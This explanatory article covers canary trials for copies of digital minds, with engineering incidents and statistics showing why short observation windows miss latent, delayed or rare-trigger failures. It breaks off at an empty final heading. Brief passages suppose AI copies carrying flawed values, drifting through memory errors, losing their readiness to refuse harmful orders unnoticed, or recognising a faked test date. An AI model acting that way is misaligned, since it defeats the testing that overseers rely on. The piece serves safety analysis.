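# Latent and delayed failures that outlast the canary observation window

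## What is a canary copy of a digital mind, and what can its observation window show?

A canary copy is a copy of a digital mind that its operators run and watch before starting the rest, so that a fault harms few copies. The digital mind may be an emulated human brain or an AI system, as long as it runs on computers and its operators can copy it exactly. They watch the canaries for a limited time, the observation window, and allow wider copying only if nothing goes wrong. Some failures take longer than the window to appear, and by then the flaw behind them may be in a very large number of copies. One proposed answer is to run the canaries faster than later copies, so that the canaries grow old first.

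Canary trials come from software companies, which use them for web services. The idea of minds copied by the million comes mostly from speculation about brain emulation. Most claims about canary copies of minds are therefore inferences from one field to another, and only a few rest on observations of existing AI systems.

### Templates and shared flaws

The economist Robin Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, describes an emulated brain as a computing device that closely mimics the signals of one particular human brain, and so has that person's mental habits and style. Nobody has built one, but Hanson thought they might become cheap within perhaps a century. His case for mass copying is that training a skilled worker is expensive, but the owner of an emulation pays to train only one copy and can then duplicate it as often as demand allows. Each duplicate starts with the original's memories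 and diverges as it has its own experiences. The template is the saved state from which many copies start.

AI systems already work much like this. When users complained that Anthropic's Claude 3 models had got worse since launch, Jason Clinton of Anthropic explained that tens of thousands of identical servers load the same file, which doesn't change afterwards. Replies still vary because the software picks each next word partly at random, but every conversation begins from the same state.

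Copying a digital mind copies its faults along with its skills. A latent flaw is a defect that is in the template from the start but has no effect until some condition is met. Every copy has the template's latent flaws, so comparing copies with one another will not reveal them. Human employees have different brains, so a weakness in one is usually not shared by all. The timing of the failures depends on the condition. If an unusual input triggers the flaw, copies fail on different days, as each one meets that input. If the flaw takes effect at a certain age, copies that started together fail together.

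In the document describing how it wants its Claude models to behave, Anthropic acknowledges that current models can act harmfully because of mistaken beliefs or flawed values. Such flaws could spread even more widely among emulations. Hanson expects most wages to go to copies of about 1,000 original people, so a flaw in one person's template would spread through a whole line of workers. A flaw in the emulation software that all the lines share would affect every line.

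### How software engineers use canaries

In 1913 the physiologist John Scott Haldane proposed carrying a canary into mines to detect dangerous gas. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's guidance on running reliable services, explains that the gas overcomes the bird sooner than a miner because the bird is smaller and breathes faster.

*Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) defines canarying in software as a partial and time-limited deployment of a change, followed by an evaluation of whether the change is safe. Engineers put the new version on a small part of the service, leave the rest alone as a control, and compare the two. They promote the change to more machines if the canary does well, and roll it back, restoring the previous version, if it does badly. The system described in the paper evaluates hundreds of thousands of changes a day at Google. It gives a pass or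 fail on the question "Is the canary meaningfully worse?" and can do so from as little as five minutes of data. It does not check whether the service is healthy in absolute terms, so a fault that the old and new versions share will pass.

The canary's errors have to be measured separately from those of the rest of the service. In an example from Google, a canary takes 5% of the traffic and fails 20% of its requests. The error rate over the whole service is then only 1%, which may look like ordinary noise, but the canary's own 20% rate is obvious.

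In *Canary analysis*, Davidovich and Chamley advise engineers against comparing the canary with the machines already in production, because those machines have been running for a while and differ in ways unrelated to the change, such as how much data they have cached. The better control is a baseline, a freshly started instance of the old version that gets the same amount and kind of traffic. This is sound practice for testing a change in code. It also deliberately removes age from the comparison, since the canary and baseline start at the same moment.

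How long do engineers wait? AWS (2021), Amazon's cloud computing business, gave its own figures in comments to the US standards agency NIST, to which it attached a 2020 article by its engineer Clare Liguori. AWS divides its data centres into Regions, and each Region into separate Availability Zones. A new version spreads through them in waves of increasing size, and each wave begins with a "one-box" stage, in which a single machine or container runs the new code. The typical schedule looks like this:

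| Stage | Where the new version runs | Shortest wait before the next step |
|---|---|---|
| One box, at the start of every wave | One machine or container, with at most 10% of the requests in its Region or Zone | 1 hour |
| Wave 1 | One Region with few requests, one Zone at a time | 12 hours |
| Wave 2 | One Region with many requests, one Zone at a time | 2 to 4 hours |
| Waves 3 to 5 | Three Regions, then up to 12, then the remainder | 2 to 4 hours after each wave |

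The whole sequence takes about four or five business days, and longer for large or critical services. The waits are minimums. A pipeline can also require a certain number of events before it moves on, such as 100 requests to a particular function, so that an hour in which nobody used the new code does not count as a test. Throughout, automatic alarms monitor the rate of failed requests, the response time, the load on processor, memory and disk, and the errors in the logs. If an alarm goes off, the system rolls the change back, often before an engineer has started investigating.

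AWS calls this waiting "bake time" and uses it to catch "slow burning" harm, which here means harm that takes hours to appear. Many AWS teams avoid releasing on Fridays because some problems take a few hours to surface and would then appear on the weekend. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* describes a similar pattern with fewer steps. Engineers install a new server on a few machines in one datacenter, observe it for a set period, extend it to the whole datacenter, observe again, and then install it everywhere.

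A canary release is designed to catch failures that are frequent and appear quickly. Spotify's glossary entry *What is a Canary Release?* describes its purpose narrowly, as finding out whether a change does "obvious harm", such as a fivefold rise in crashes or an extra 200 milliseconds of delay. The usual hold is a few hours to a day. Even for ordinary software, many failures are left to other defences. The navigation company Waze estimates, according to Davidovich and Chamley, that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that users notice, though this is the company's estimate of its own results.

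Short windows are tolerable for web services partly because the software seldom runs for long without being replaced. Amazon's teams release changes several times a day, and AWS updates the outside components in its code at least weekly, so a flaw that takes three years of continuous running to appear would rarely do so. Commercial pressure also keeps windows short. Google observes that a team which releases daily cannot run one canary at a time for a week. The pressure could be much stronger for digital minds. Hanson expects an economy of emulations to double every few weeks, so an operator who held back a useful template for 30 days would be doing so while the economy roughly doubled.

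A canary can also miss a flaw that is already active if its effects are slight or scattered. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025. Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and deploys to small canary groups before a wider release. One fault, introduced on 5 August, sent about 0.8% of the requests for one model to the wrong kind of server. Engineers did not start investigating until late August. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing made the misrouting more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of that model's requests. The tests had missed the problem in part because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

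Another of the three faults was latent in the strict sense. A bug in the compiler, the program that translates the company's code into instructions for the chips, could make the software discard the most probable next word in certain configurations. A workaround from December 2024 had been accidentally masking the bug. In August 2025 engineers removed the workaround, believing that they had fixed the underlying cause, and the bug began to affect answers. All three faults were in the machinery that serves the model, and the model file itself was sound, so they are evidence about canary releases and not about flaws in a mind. They do show that copies running from identical files can behave differently, because their behaviour also depends on software and hardware.

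Google adds that for systems that process long jobs, such as video encoding, the canary should last at least as long as one unit of work. This rule hardly matters for a website, where a request takes a few seconds. But a digital mind might spend a year on one project, and the rule would then make a 30-day window too short, even without considering ageing.

### Clock time, subjective time and subjective age

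Clock time is the time that passes outside the computer, and subjective time is time as measured by the mind's own processing. The two can differ because operators can run the same mind on faster or slower hardware. The ratio of subjective to clock time is the speed-up factor. Hanson calls an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed a "kilo-em" and one running at a thousandth of human speed a "milli-em".

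A copy's subjective age is the subjective time it has run since it started from the template. After one week of clock time, a copy running at 100 times human speed has a subjective age of 700 days, or nearly two years. A copy running at human speed has aged seven days, and one saved to disk and never started has not aged at all.

When Hanson writes that most working emulations will be at a subjective age of 50 or more, he includes the life the mind had before copying. That total matters for a person's skills and character, but for a canary trial the useful number is the time since copying, because every copy inherits what happened to the template before then.

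Subjective time has a natural unit for an emulated brain, because the original brain ran at a known speed. An AI system has no such original, so its subjective time could be measured by the amount of text it has processed in one continuous run or by the number of tasks it has completed, and these measures may disagree. "Subjective" here means only that time is counted by processing rather than by the calendar, which leaves open whether an AI system has experiences.

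Hanson suggests that emulations can get a good picture of how their own lives will go by watching older copies of themselves in the same jobs. This resembles a canary trial, but it works only if some copies are older than others.

### A flaw that acts at three years

Suppose a template contains a latent flaw, of any kind, that acts when a copy reaches a subjective age of three years, or 1,095 days (an invented figure). The operators start some canary copies at ordinary speed, watch them for 30 days, and see nothing wrong. The next day they start a billion copies, also at ordinary speed.

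The window covered less than 3% of the time the flaw takes to have an effect. Better monitoring would not have helped, because on day 30 there was no effect to monitor. More canaries would not have helped either. Ten thousand of them would have accumulated more than 800 years of running time, but none would have been more than 30 days old. A baseline started from an earlier template on the same day would have looked equally healthy, so the canary would have passed.

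If the operators keep the canaries running after the window, they fail on day 1,095. The billion minds started on day 31, so they fail on day 1,126. The operators then have 31 days to notice the canaries' failure, find its cause and repair a billion minds that are still working normally. If they shut the canaries down when the trial ended, as a time-limited release would suggest, they get no warning.

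All billion copies then fail on the same day. AWS designs its services to survive the loss of an entire Availability Zone, and during a rollout it keeps at least 66% of a service's capacity healthy. Both precautions depend on most machines being sound at any given moment. Neither helps when the copies share a flaw and a starting date, because the copies that could have taken over the work fail too.

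The problem is worse if the main population runs faster than the canaries. Hanson expects typical working emulations to run at about 1,000 times human speed, so they would live through three subjective years in little more than a clock day. A billion such copies would overtake the canaries in age within the first hour and reach the flaw almost three years before them. An observation window stated in clock days therefore means little unless the operators also state how fast the canaries ran and how fast the rest will run.

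If the speeds were reversed and the canaries ran at 100 times human speed, they would reach three subjective years on the eleventh clock day of the 30-day window, and the operators would see the failure before starting any of the billion copies. Haldane's bird had the same kind of lead over the miners because it breathed faster. The canaries in a software release run at the same pace as the machines that follow them, so they have no such lead.

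## Which kinds of failure appear only after the observation window?

The three-year flaw was an invented example, but one company has sold storage drives with a very similar flaw. Besides age, a machine can fail late because of the total amount it has processed, a rare input, or a particular date. In other cases, the damage happens immediately but the symptoms appear later.

Each kind of failure has a well-documented case in ordinary hardware or software, mostly in the operators' own accounts. None of these machines was a mind, so any comparison with copied minds is an inference.

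| What sets off the failure | Documented case | Delay before the failure showed |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed age | HPE solid-state drives | 32,768 hours of running |
| Accumulated exposure | Patriot battery at Dhahran, February 1991 | About 20 hours of continuous running |
| A rare trigger | Google Cloud, 12 June 2025 | 14 days after the rollout began |
| A calendar date | Zune music players, 31 December 2008 | Until the first leap year after the 2006 launch ended |
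| Damage with late symptoms | Azure Front Door, 29 October 2025 | About 5 minutes after a server received the bad data |

Whether a failure counts as late depends on the length of the observation window. A failure that took five minutes to appear was late for Azure because the rollout paused for only about one minute at each stage.

### A fixed age

In November 2019 Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) told customers that a firmware defect would make some of its solid-state drives fail after 32,768 hours of operation, or 3 years, 270 days and 8 hours. HPE had learned of the defect from the drives' manufacturer. HPE (2019) warned that customers would not be able to recover a failed drive or its data, and that drives put into service at the same time would "likely fail nearly simultaneously".

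The cause may be a counter overflow. The failure hour, 32,768, is 2 to the power of 15, one more than the largest value that a signed 16-bit integer, a common format for small counters, can hold. If the firmware counted hours in that format, the count would have overflowed at exactly that hour. The Register (2019) asked HPE whether a counter was to blame but had no answer when it published. HPE's bulletin mentions only a firmware defect, so the overflow is a good guess but unconfirmed.

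A few months later, in February 2020, a supplier told HPE about a second defect that would make certain other drives fail at 40,000 hours (4 years, 206 days and 16 hours). HPE's bulletin of 20 March, which StorageNewsletter's *Some SAS SSDs From HPE and Other Companies* (2020) reproduces, describes this defect as unrelated to the first. A simple overflow would not explain it, because 40,000 is not a power of two. According to Red Hat's *Some OEM SSD Models Manufactured before March, 2020 fail after 40,000 hours*, Cisco and Dell had also sold drives with the defect, and the affected models came from SanDisk. A customer who bought servers from two of these vendors to spread the risk could therefore have received drives with the same defect from both.

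Data centres normally protect against drive failures with RAID, which spreads data over several drives so that the loss of one does no harm. A RAID 5 group survives one failed drive, and if drives fail at different times, engineers can replace it before another fails. But if an engineer fills a server with identical new drives on one afternoon, they all reach 32,768 hours on the same afternoon. HPE's second bulletin gives a RAID 5 group with two failed drives as an example of lost data.

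Something like this may have happened to Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. On 8 July 2022 its main and fallback servers both failed, and the site had to restore its data from backups. The Stack reported that people posting on Hacker News and elsewhere suspected the 40,000-hour defect. Hacker News attributed the outage only to a disk failure, so the link is likely but unproven.

HPE was able to warn its customers because the supplier found the defects before most of the drives were old enough to fail. HPE calculated from its shipping dates that, except for one product, no drive could reach 40,000 hours before October 2020, which left customers about half a year to install new firmware. For the earlier defect, HPE released the repair for eight models on 22 November and for the rest in the week of 9 December, because the drives in the second batch were too new to fail in the meantime.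 Once operators know the age at which a flaw acts, they can calculate which machines need repair first. The drives counted only hours with the power on, so a spare that had spent four years on a shelf was no closer to failing from these defects.

A counter could cause the same kind of failure in an emulated brain. Suppose the emulation software advances the brain in one-millisecond steps and counts them with an unsigned 32-bit integer. The counter would overflow after 4,294,967,296 steps, or 49.7 subjective days. Canaries running at human speed would pass a 30-day window, and every copy started together would stop on its fiftieth day. At 1,000 times human speed, they would stop after about 72 minutes of real time.

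Engineers can easily test a counter by setting it to a value just short of its limit. They might not be able to do that if the age-dependent change were in the brain itself, because there might be no single number to set. Staggered starts would help in either case. If the operators started a million copies evenly over a year, about 2,700 would reach the fatal age each day, and the owners of the rest could learn of the problem from the first day's failures.

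### Accumulated exposure

Other flaws do not cause failure at a fixed age because their effects build up with use. A program that runs continuously can get worse although its code does not change, which engineers call software ageing. A common cause is a memory leak, in which a program takes memory for a task and does not release it afterwards. Suppose a program on a machine with 64 gigabytes of memory leaks 10 megabytes an hour. After 30 days it has lost about 11% of the memory and still works normally. The memory runs out after about 267 days, or sooner if the program is busier, because leaks usually grow with the number of tasks.

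Rounding errors can also accumulate, and in one case this contributed to 28 deaths. On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Alpha Battery, a Patriot air defence battery protecting the air base there, had not tried to intercept it. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, traced the failure to the battery's clock.

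The Patriot's computer counted the time since it was last switched on in tenths of a second, as a whole number. To predict where a missile would be when the radar next looked, it had to convert this count into a number with a fractional part. Its registers, the small stores it used for arithmetic, held only 24 bits, so the conversion dropped a little precision each time. The loss was about one part in a million, but it was proportional to the count, and the count grew for as long as the system stayed on. The error moved the range gate, the area of sky in which the radar looked for the missile. GAO calculated the effect:

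| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Officials at the Patriot Project Office, which maintained the software, said the system could no longer track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50%. Israeli users had measured a shift of 20% after 8 hours. The shift grows linearly, so it reaches 50% after 20 hours, and Alpha Battery had been running for over 100 hours.

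The Patriot's designers built it to defend Europe against aircraft, and expected crews to move it often and operate it for only a few hours at each site. In the Gulf the batteries mostly stayed in one place. American commanders chose not to attach data recorders because they feared a recorder might shut the system down, so the measurements came from Israel. The project office changed the software six times during the conflict, and each update required switching the battery off for at least an hour or two. This reset the clock to zero, so each update probably also cleared the accumulated error.

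The Israeli data reached the project office on 11 February. The office released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February it warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but it did not say how many hours that meant. Officials assumed that nobody ran the system long enough to lose track of a target. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have removed the error. The new software arrived in Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

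An HPE drive with 32,000 hours of use showed no sign of trouble, but the Patriot's error was present in the first hour and measurable in the eighth. The Israeli data was enough to calculate the 20-hour limit, although according to GAO, Army officials did not use it for that purpose. A short trial can therefore reveal this kind of failure if it records a quantity that is getting worse and someone extrapolates the trend. A trial that checked only whether the system still worked would have passed the Patriot at eight hours, because the battery could still track a Scud.

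A digital mind that keeps its memories could decline gradually. An AI system might make small mistakes in its notes and then build on them, or an emulated person might become a little more cynical with each difficult client. The speed of the decline depends on what the copy does. Copies in different jobs would fail at different times, and the busiest would usually fail first, so they could act as unplanned canaries for the rest. A million copies doing identical work from the same starting date would have no such spread. Extrapolating the decline would also be less reliable than it was for the Patriot, where the error followed from arithmetic, because a mind may cope well with a growing burden for a long time and then fail suddenly.

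### A rare trigger

Even a long enough trial can also miss a flaw if nothing triggers it during the trial. On 12 June 2025, much of Google Cloud, which rents computers and software to other companies, began refusing requests worldwide. Google's incident report, which Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces in full, traces the outage to Service Control, the program that checks whether each request is authorised and within the customer's quota.

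On 29 May Google added a new kind of quota check to Service Control and released it region by region, the type of staged rollout that canary trials depend on. No region had any trouble, because the faulty code ran only if a certain kind of policy was present, and there was none during the rollout. ThousandEyes (2025), a network monitoring company, described the code as dormant until the policy change.

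At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with unintended blank fields entered the database that Service Control reads. Google copies such data to all its regions within seconds. In every region, the new code tried to read a missing value, had no way to handle the error, and crashed. When Service Control restarted, it read the same policy and crashed again.

By then the code had run in Google's regions around the world for up to two weeks. Another month of waiting or more machines would not have exposed the failure without a policy of the right kind. Running more copies for longer can raise the chance of meeting a rare trigger, but the chance of meeting this one during the rollout was zero.

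Google released code to its regions in stages, but a separate system sent policies to all of them at once because quotas have to match worldwide. After the outage, Google promised to spread such data gradually, leaving time to detect problems. It also said it should have put the new check behind a feature flag, a switch that lets engineers turn a feature on for a few projects at a time, starting with Google's own. The company believes it would then have caught the fault before customers were affected.

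Recovery was quick at first because the engineers who wrote the check had included an emergency switch to turn it off. Google's staff were working on the problem within 2 minutes, identified the cause within 10, had the switch ready after about 25, and had applied it everywhere within 40. In the larger regions, so many copies of Service Control then restarted together that they overloaded the database they all needed, and full recovery in one region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. The programs lacked the standard precaution of waiting a random interval before retrying. Google also took about an hour to post its first public notice because the outage had disabled the system that publishes such notices.

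An unusual request, a particular argument, or a combination of circumstances that no tester thought of could trigger a latent failure in a digital mind. Copies that work separately would fail at different times, so operators could easily dismiss the first cases as bad luck. The spread would also give them time to act if they recognised a common cause.

Copies of a mind may also share sources of information. If they all read the same news or receive the same instruction from their operators, a rare trigger reaches them all within seconds, as the blank policy reached Google's regions. The canaries would have passed because nobody had sent that message yet. An operator that starts copies carefully but takes no care over what it later broadcasts to them repeats Google's mistake. If a billion copies failed and restarted together, they might also overload their shared storage, as Service Control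 did.

### A calendar date

On 31 December 2008, Microsoft's Zune portable music players froze when owners switched them on. Only the 30-gigabyte model from 2006 was affected. The Los Angeles Times' *Surviving Z2K* (2009) reported an estimated one million disabled players. Microsoft's *30GB Zune issues noted today, related to time and the leap year* (2008) attributed the failure to a fault in how the internal clock handled leap years. Microsoft issued no repair that day and instead told owners to let the battery run down and restart the player after noon, Greenwich time, on 1 January.

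*Leap year and the Zune* (2009) goes through the code line by line. The clock stored the date as a number of days counted from the start of 1980. To find the year, the program ran a loop that subtracted 365 days for each ordinary year and 366 for each leap year while more than 365 days remained.

On 31 December 2008 the loop worked correctly until it reached 2008 with 366 days remaining. It continued because 366 is more than 365, but for a leap year the program subtracted 366 days only if more than 366 remained. It therefore subtracted nothing and repeated endlessly with the same numbers. A day later 367 days remained, so the program could subtract 366 and finish.

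Every one of these players had the flaw from the day it left the factory, but it froze only on the last day of a leap year, which comes once in 1,461 days. Neither 2006 nor 2007 was a leap year, so a canary could have run through both years without a fault. *Leap year and the Zune* points out that one test using the last day of any leap year would have revealed the flaw, and that the same players would freeze again on 31 December 2012.

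A player taken out of its box that morning would freeze just like one that had been in use for two years, so staggering the starting dates would not have helped. A difference in design did protect the other models. Microsoft told customers that the fault involved a part found only in the 30-gigabyte model (answers reproduced in Bott, 2008).

Digital minds would also depend on software that reads the date. A security certificate could expire and cut off every copy from its memory store. An AI system that receives the current date with its instructions might behave differently once that date is far beyond anything in its training data. In either case, all copies would fail together, regardless of their subjective age or speed.

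Setting a test player's clock forward would have caught the Zune failure. Operators could test the software around a digital mind the same way. The mind itself is harder to test like this because it might notice that the date doesn't fit the rest of what it can see. Some dates also matter because of events that happen on them, and changing a clock can't make those events happen early.

### Damage now, symptoms later

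Azure Front Door is a Microsoft service that carries internet traffic to many companies' websites and applications through more than 200 sites around the world. When a customer changes a setting, one part of the system translates the change into data the servers at these sites can use, and another sends out that data in stages. The servers in each stage must report that they are healthy before the next stage begins.

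On 29 October 2025 this procedure worked as designed and still spread a fault worldwide. Pingoru's *Rise Up incident* (2025), which reproduces Microsoft's review, gives the times in UTC. At 15:35, a series of valid customer changes, handled by two different versions of the translating software, produced data that the servers could not process correctly. The data reached a test stage at 15:36, but the servers there kept reporting that they were healthy. The rollout paused for its usual minute or so between stages, and most sites had the data by 15:39. The first servers crashed at 15:41, and the crashes had spread to all sites by 15:45.

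*Azure Front Door* (2025), by Microsoft managers Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, explains why the crash came late. A server loaded the new settings, reported success, and only later cleared the old ones in the background. The bug was in the cleanup code that tracks which data is still in use. The health checks ran before the cleanup, so they did not catch the bug.

The delay also let the fault into the backup. After each successful rollout, the system saved a "last known good" copy of all settings, which it could restore automatically if a later change caused trouble. This rollout counted as successful, so the saved copy included the bad settings. Microsoft decided against restoring that copy or an earlier one because it wanted to keep the system stable. Engineers removed the bad settings from the latest copy by hand and began sending out the corrected version at 17:40, two hours after the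 crashes began. The servers then had to reload all customers' settings, and the outage ended at 00:05.

The same service had failed for a different reason twenty days earlier, on 9 October. The protection system had correctly blocked some faulty data, but engineers cleaning up by hand then bypassed that system. The canary stage therefore could not stop the data, which crashed servers mainly in Europe and Africa.

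Microsoft responded to the delay in two ways. It lengthened the pauses and added more stages, including one before the canary stage, so that a change took about 45 minutes to reach all sites instead of 5 to 10. It also made the servers finish processing new settings before reporting success, which Tiwari and colleagues expected to expose any similar problem within 10 seconds at every stage. The second repair seems more valuable, because a longer pause helps only if it is longer than the delay, and Microsoft learned the length of the delay from the outage itself.

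Other safeguards assume that some bad data will get through:

- If the main process on a server crashes, the processes that handle customers' traffic now carry on with the last settings that worked.
- Microsoft cut the time needed to restore a crashed server from about four and a half hours to one, and aimed for less than 10 minutes by March 2026.
- Some of Microsoft's own critical services gained a separate set of servers that runs on settings a day old.
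- A process called the Food Taster, planned for January 2026, would load new settings on each server before any process that handles traffic. If it crashed, customers would notice nothing.

Microsoft intended to cut the 45-minute window to about 15 minutes once the Food Taster was in place. Customers want their changes to take effect quickly, and the pressure to shorten the window returned within weeks of the outage.

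The nearest equivalent in a digital mind would be an experience or an edit whose harm stays hidden for a long time. An AI system might store a false statement in its memory and first use it months later. Operators might alter an emulated brain to make it calmer and find out after a year that it has stopped caring about its work. If the harm happened before the operators saved the template for copying, every copy would carry it, and copies started together would probably show it at around the same time. Harm done after copying would appear at scattered times, unless one update had reached all the copies, in which case the failures would follow the order of the rollout, as they did at Azure.

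The ruined backup is perhaps the most important part of the case for anyone who plans to copy minds. Suppose operators save a copy's state every week, and some harm takes 60 days to show. By the time anyone notices, at least eight saved states contain the harm, and all of them looked healthy when they were saved. Restarting from the most recent would bring the problem back. A saved state counts as good only after copies of it have run for longer than the longest delay the operators want to guard against. The day-old settings at Azure apply the same idea on a small scale, because they give each change a day to fail somewhere else first.

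### Mixed causes and silent failures

Few real incidents have a single cause. The Azure outage needed a rare trigger, a particular sequence of changes across two software versions, and a delayed effect. Tiwari and colleagues say that Microsoft rolls out new versions of the service's own software over two to three weeks, and that hidden bugs can still survive until a specific combination of traffic and settings exposes them. Failures with combined causes are harder to catch in a trial because the canary has to meet all the conditions at once. For example, a mind might have a flaw that a certain kind of request triggers, but only in copies that have worked for more than a year. Fresh copies would handle the request well, and old copies that never received it would also seem healthy.

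By GAO's figures, the Patriot battery had passed its limit about 80 hours before the attack, but nobody knew, because its inability to track a Scud could only show when one arrived. A drive that dies or a player that freezes gets attention immediately, which is partly why such cases are so well documented. Like the battery, a digital mind could lose an ability it seldom needs, such as the readiness to refuse a harmful order, and still do its daily work well. Its operators would find out only when they tested that ability or a situation called for it.

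## How much does a trial without failures prove?

Suppose operators start 1,000 canary copies from one template, watch them for 30 days at ordinary speed, and see no failures. The share of a billion later copies that could still fail within a year depends on how the risk of failure changes with age, which the trial doesn't show. If the risk is the same at every age, the upper limit is about 4%. If it climbs steeply with age, the limit is over 99%.

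### If the risk stays constant

The hazard rate is the chance that a copy fails in the next unit of time if it has not failed already. The simplest assumption is that this rate is constant, so a copy that is still working at the start of its 300th day is as likely to fail that day as it was on its first. Here λ is the daily rate, N is the number of canaries, and T is the subjective age they reach, in days.

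One canary gets through a day with probability 1 − λ, and through T days with probability (1 − λ)^T. If the canaries fail independently of one another, the chance that all N of them get through is (1 − λ)^(N×T), which for a small λ is very close to e^(−λ×N×T). The operators cannot observe λ directly, but they can work out how large it could be before a clean trial would be surprising. Statisticians usually draw that line at 5%. The expression falls to 5% when λ×N×T reaches 2.996, so the highest rate that still fits the result is about

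λ = 3 / (N × T)

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule of three to surgeons who had never seen a particular complication. Under this rule, the risk after n operations without the complication could still be as high as 3/n, provided n is over 30. A surgeon with 300 such operations can therefore rule out a risk above 1%, but not a risk of 0.5%.

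The 1,000 canaries ran without a failure for 30,000 mind-days, where a mind-day is one copy running for one subjective day. At 95% confidence, the upper limit on the hazard rate is 3/30,000, or one failure in 10,000 mind-days. At any higher rate, fewer than one trial in 20 would have ended without a failure. The true rate may be zero, but at the upper limit about 3.6% of copies would fail within a year, which is 36 million out of a billion. At 99% confidence, the upper limit rises to 4.6/30,000.

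Only the product N×T appears in the formula. A thousand copies watched for 30 days, 30,000 copies watched for one day, and 82 copies watched for a year all give about the same limit. Copies of a digital mind are easy to make, so a team can shorten the trial by running more of them.

The calculation also assumes that each canary is an independent chance for the flaw to show and that the operators notice every failure. A thousand identical canaries doing identical work are closer to one chance than to a thousand. If the monitors catch only half of all failures, the limit doubles.

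### If the risk rises with age

Reliability engineers seldom expect a product's failure rate to stay constant over its whole life. IEEE's *Failure Rate* describes the "bathtub curve", in which the rate falls at first as weak units fail, stays roughly level for a long time, and then rises as the survivors wear out. Engineers often model each phase with a Weibull distribution, whose shape parameter k determines how the failure rate changes with age. The rate falls when k is below 1 and is constant when k = 1. It grows in proportion to age when k = 2, and with the square of age when k = 3.

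The bound for a Weibull hazard takes three steps:

1. Add up the hazard rate over a copy's life to get its cumulative hazard H. The share of copies that have failed by age t is 1 − e^(−H(t)). For a Weibull distribution, H(t) = (t/η)^k, where η is the age by which about 63% of copies have failed.
2. The chance that N canaries all survive to age T is e^(−N×H(T)). Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for H(T) of about 3/N.
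3. Dividing H(A), for some later age A, by H(T) cancels the unknown η and leaves (A/T)^k. The upper limit for the cumulative hazard at age A is therefore (3/N) × (A/T)^k.

In the example, 3/N is 0.003 and A/T is 365/30, or about 12.2. For k = 1, the limit on the cumulative hazard at one year is 0.0365, so up to 4% of copies could have failed by then. For k = 2, the limit is 0.44, and up to 36% could have failed. For k = 3, it is 5.4, and over 99% could have failed. When k is above 1, copies and time are also no longer interchangeable, as the following table shows for three trials of about 30,000 mind-days each.

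| Trial without failures | Largest share failed at one year, k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 copies for 1 day | 4% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 1,000 copies for 30 days | 4% | 36% | Over 99% |
| 82 copies for 365 days | 4% | 4% | 4% |

The 82 old canaries give the same result for every k because the operators have watched them to the age in question and don't have to extrapolate. When k is above 1, extending the observation window helps more than adding canaries. Doubling the window does as much as multiplying the number of canaries by 2^k, which is eight for k = 3. To bring the limit for k = 3 down to 4%, the operators could run the 1,000 canaries for 159 days or 148,000 canaries for 30 days. This is the statistical reason for wanting canaries that age faster than real time.

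The case k = 3 is plausible. If a template's copies follow that curve with η at 208 days, half of them would fail by day 184, yet the template would still have a 5% chance of passing the 30-day trial with all 1,000 canaries healthy.

So the operators need to know k, but they can't estimate it from a trial without failures. According to JMP's *Statistical Methods in Reliability*, most zero-failure test plans require the engineer to assume that the shape parameter k is known. ReliaSoft's *Design of Reliability Tests* warns that a test without failures can't reveal whether the assumption about the failure rate is wrong. A bearing manufacturer can estimate k from earlier bearings that its engineers ran to failure. Nobody has records of emulated minds running for decades, because no such minds exist.

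The failure rate of digital minds could fall with age, but the comparison with software is poor evidence that it does. Minitab's *Hazard functions in reliability analysis* gives errors in a computer program as an example of a falling hazard rate, with k below 1. For k = 0.5, the 30-day trial would limit failures in the first year to about 1%. But the rate falls for ordinary products mainly because weak units fail early and leave the stronger ones, and copies from one template contain no weaker units. It falls for software mainly because programmers repair the errors that users report, whereas a mind that keeps learning changes even if nobody touches its code.

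### If the flaw acts at a fixed age

As k grows, the Weibull curve approaches a step, with almost all failures occurring at η. The HPE drives failed this way. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from evidence, shows that a failure-free trial ending before η barely lowers the probability of such a flaw.

Suppose that before a 30-day trial, the operators think there is a 10% chance that the template contains a flaw that causes failures at three years. If the template is otherwise sound, the trial will show no failures whether or not the flaw is there, so the operators should still put the chance at 10% afterwards, even if they ran a million canaries. A trial without failures does rule out flaws that cause failures at a fixed age within the first 30 days, because even one canary would have shown those.

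### If the flaw waits for a rare trigger

A failure with a rare trigger depends on the requests a copy receives, not on the copy's age. Suppose a particular kind of request makes copies fail, and each copy has a one in ten million chance of receiving it on any day. The hazard rate is constant, so the number of copies multiplied by time is the right measure of exposure, but the trial is far too small to reliably reveal the failure.

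Suppose a flaw has a trigger that comes up on average once in 10 million mind-days. Canaries that run for 30,000 mind-days have a 0.3% chance of meeting it. An operator who began with a 10% suspicion that such a flaw existed should lower it to 9.97% after a clean trial. A billion copies would accumulate as many mind-days as the canaries in under three seconds. They would meet the trigger about 100 times a day, and the first failure would come after about 14 minutes on average.

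To have a 95% chance of meeting this trigger at least once, the canaries need 30 million mind-days, which means a million copies for 30 days or 1,000 copies for 82 years. More generally, to show with 95% confidence that a billion copies will have less than one failure a day, the operators need three billion mind-days without a failure, as much as the whole population accumulates in three days. A trial that large would hardly count as a canary, because a canary is meant to expose only a few copies to a fault.

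These figures assume that the canaries encounter the same mix of situations as the later copies. If operators test them only on a fixed list of tasks, the chance of encountering a trigger outside the list is zero, as it was during the rollout of Google's faulty quota check.

### The limits of testing

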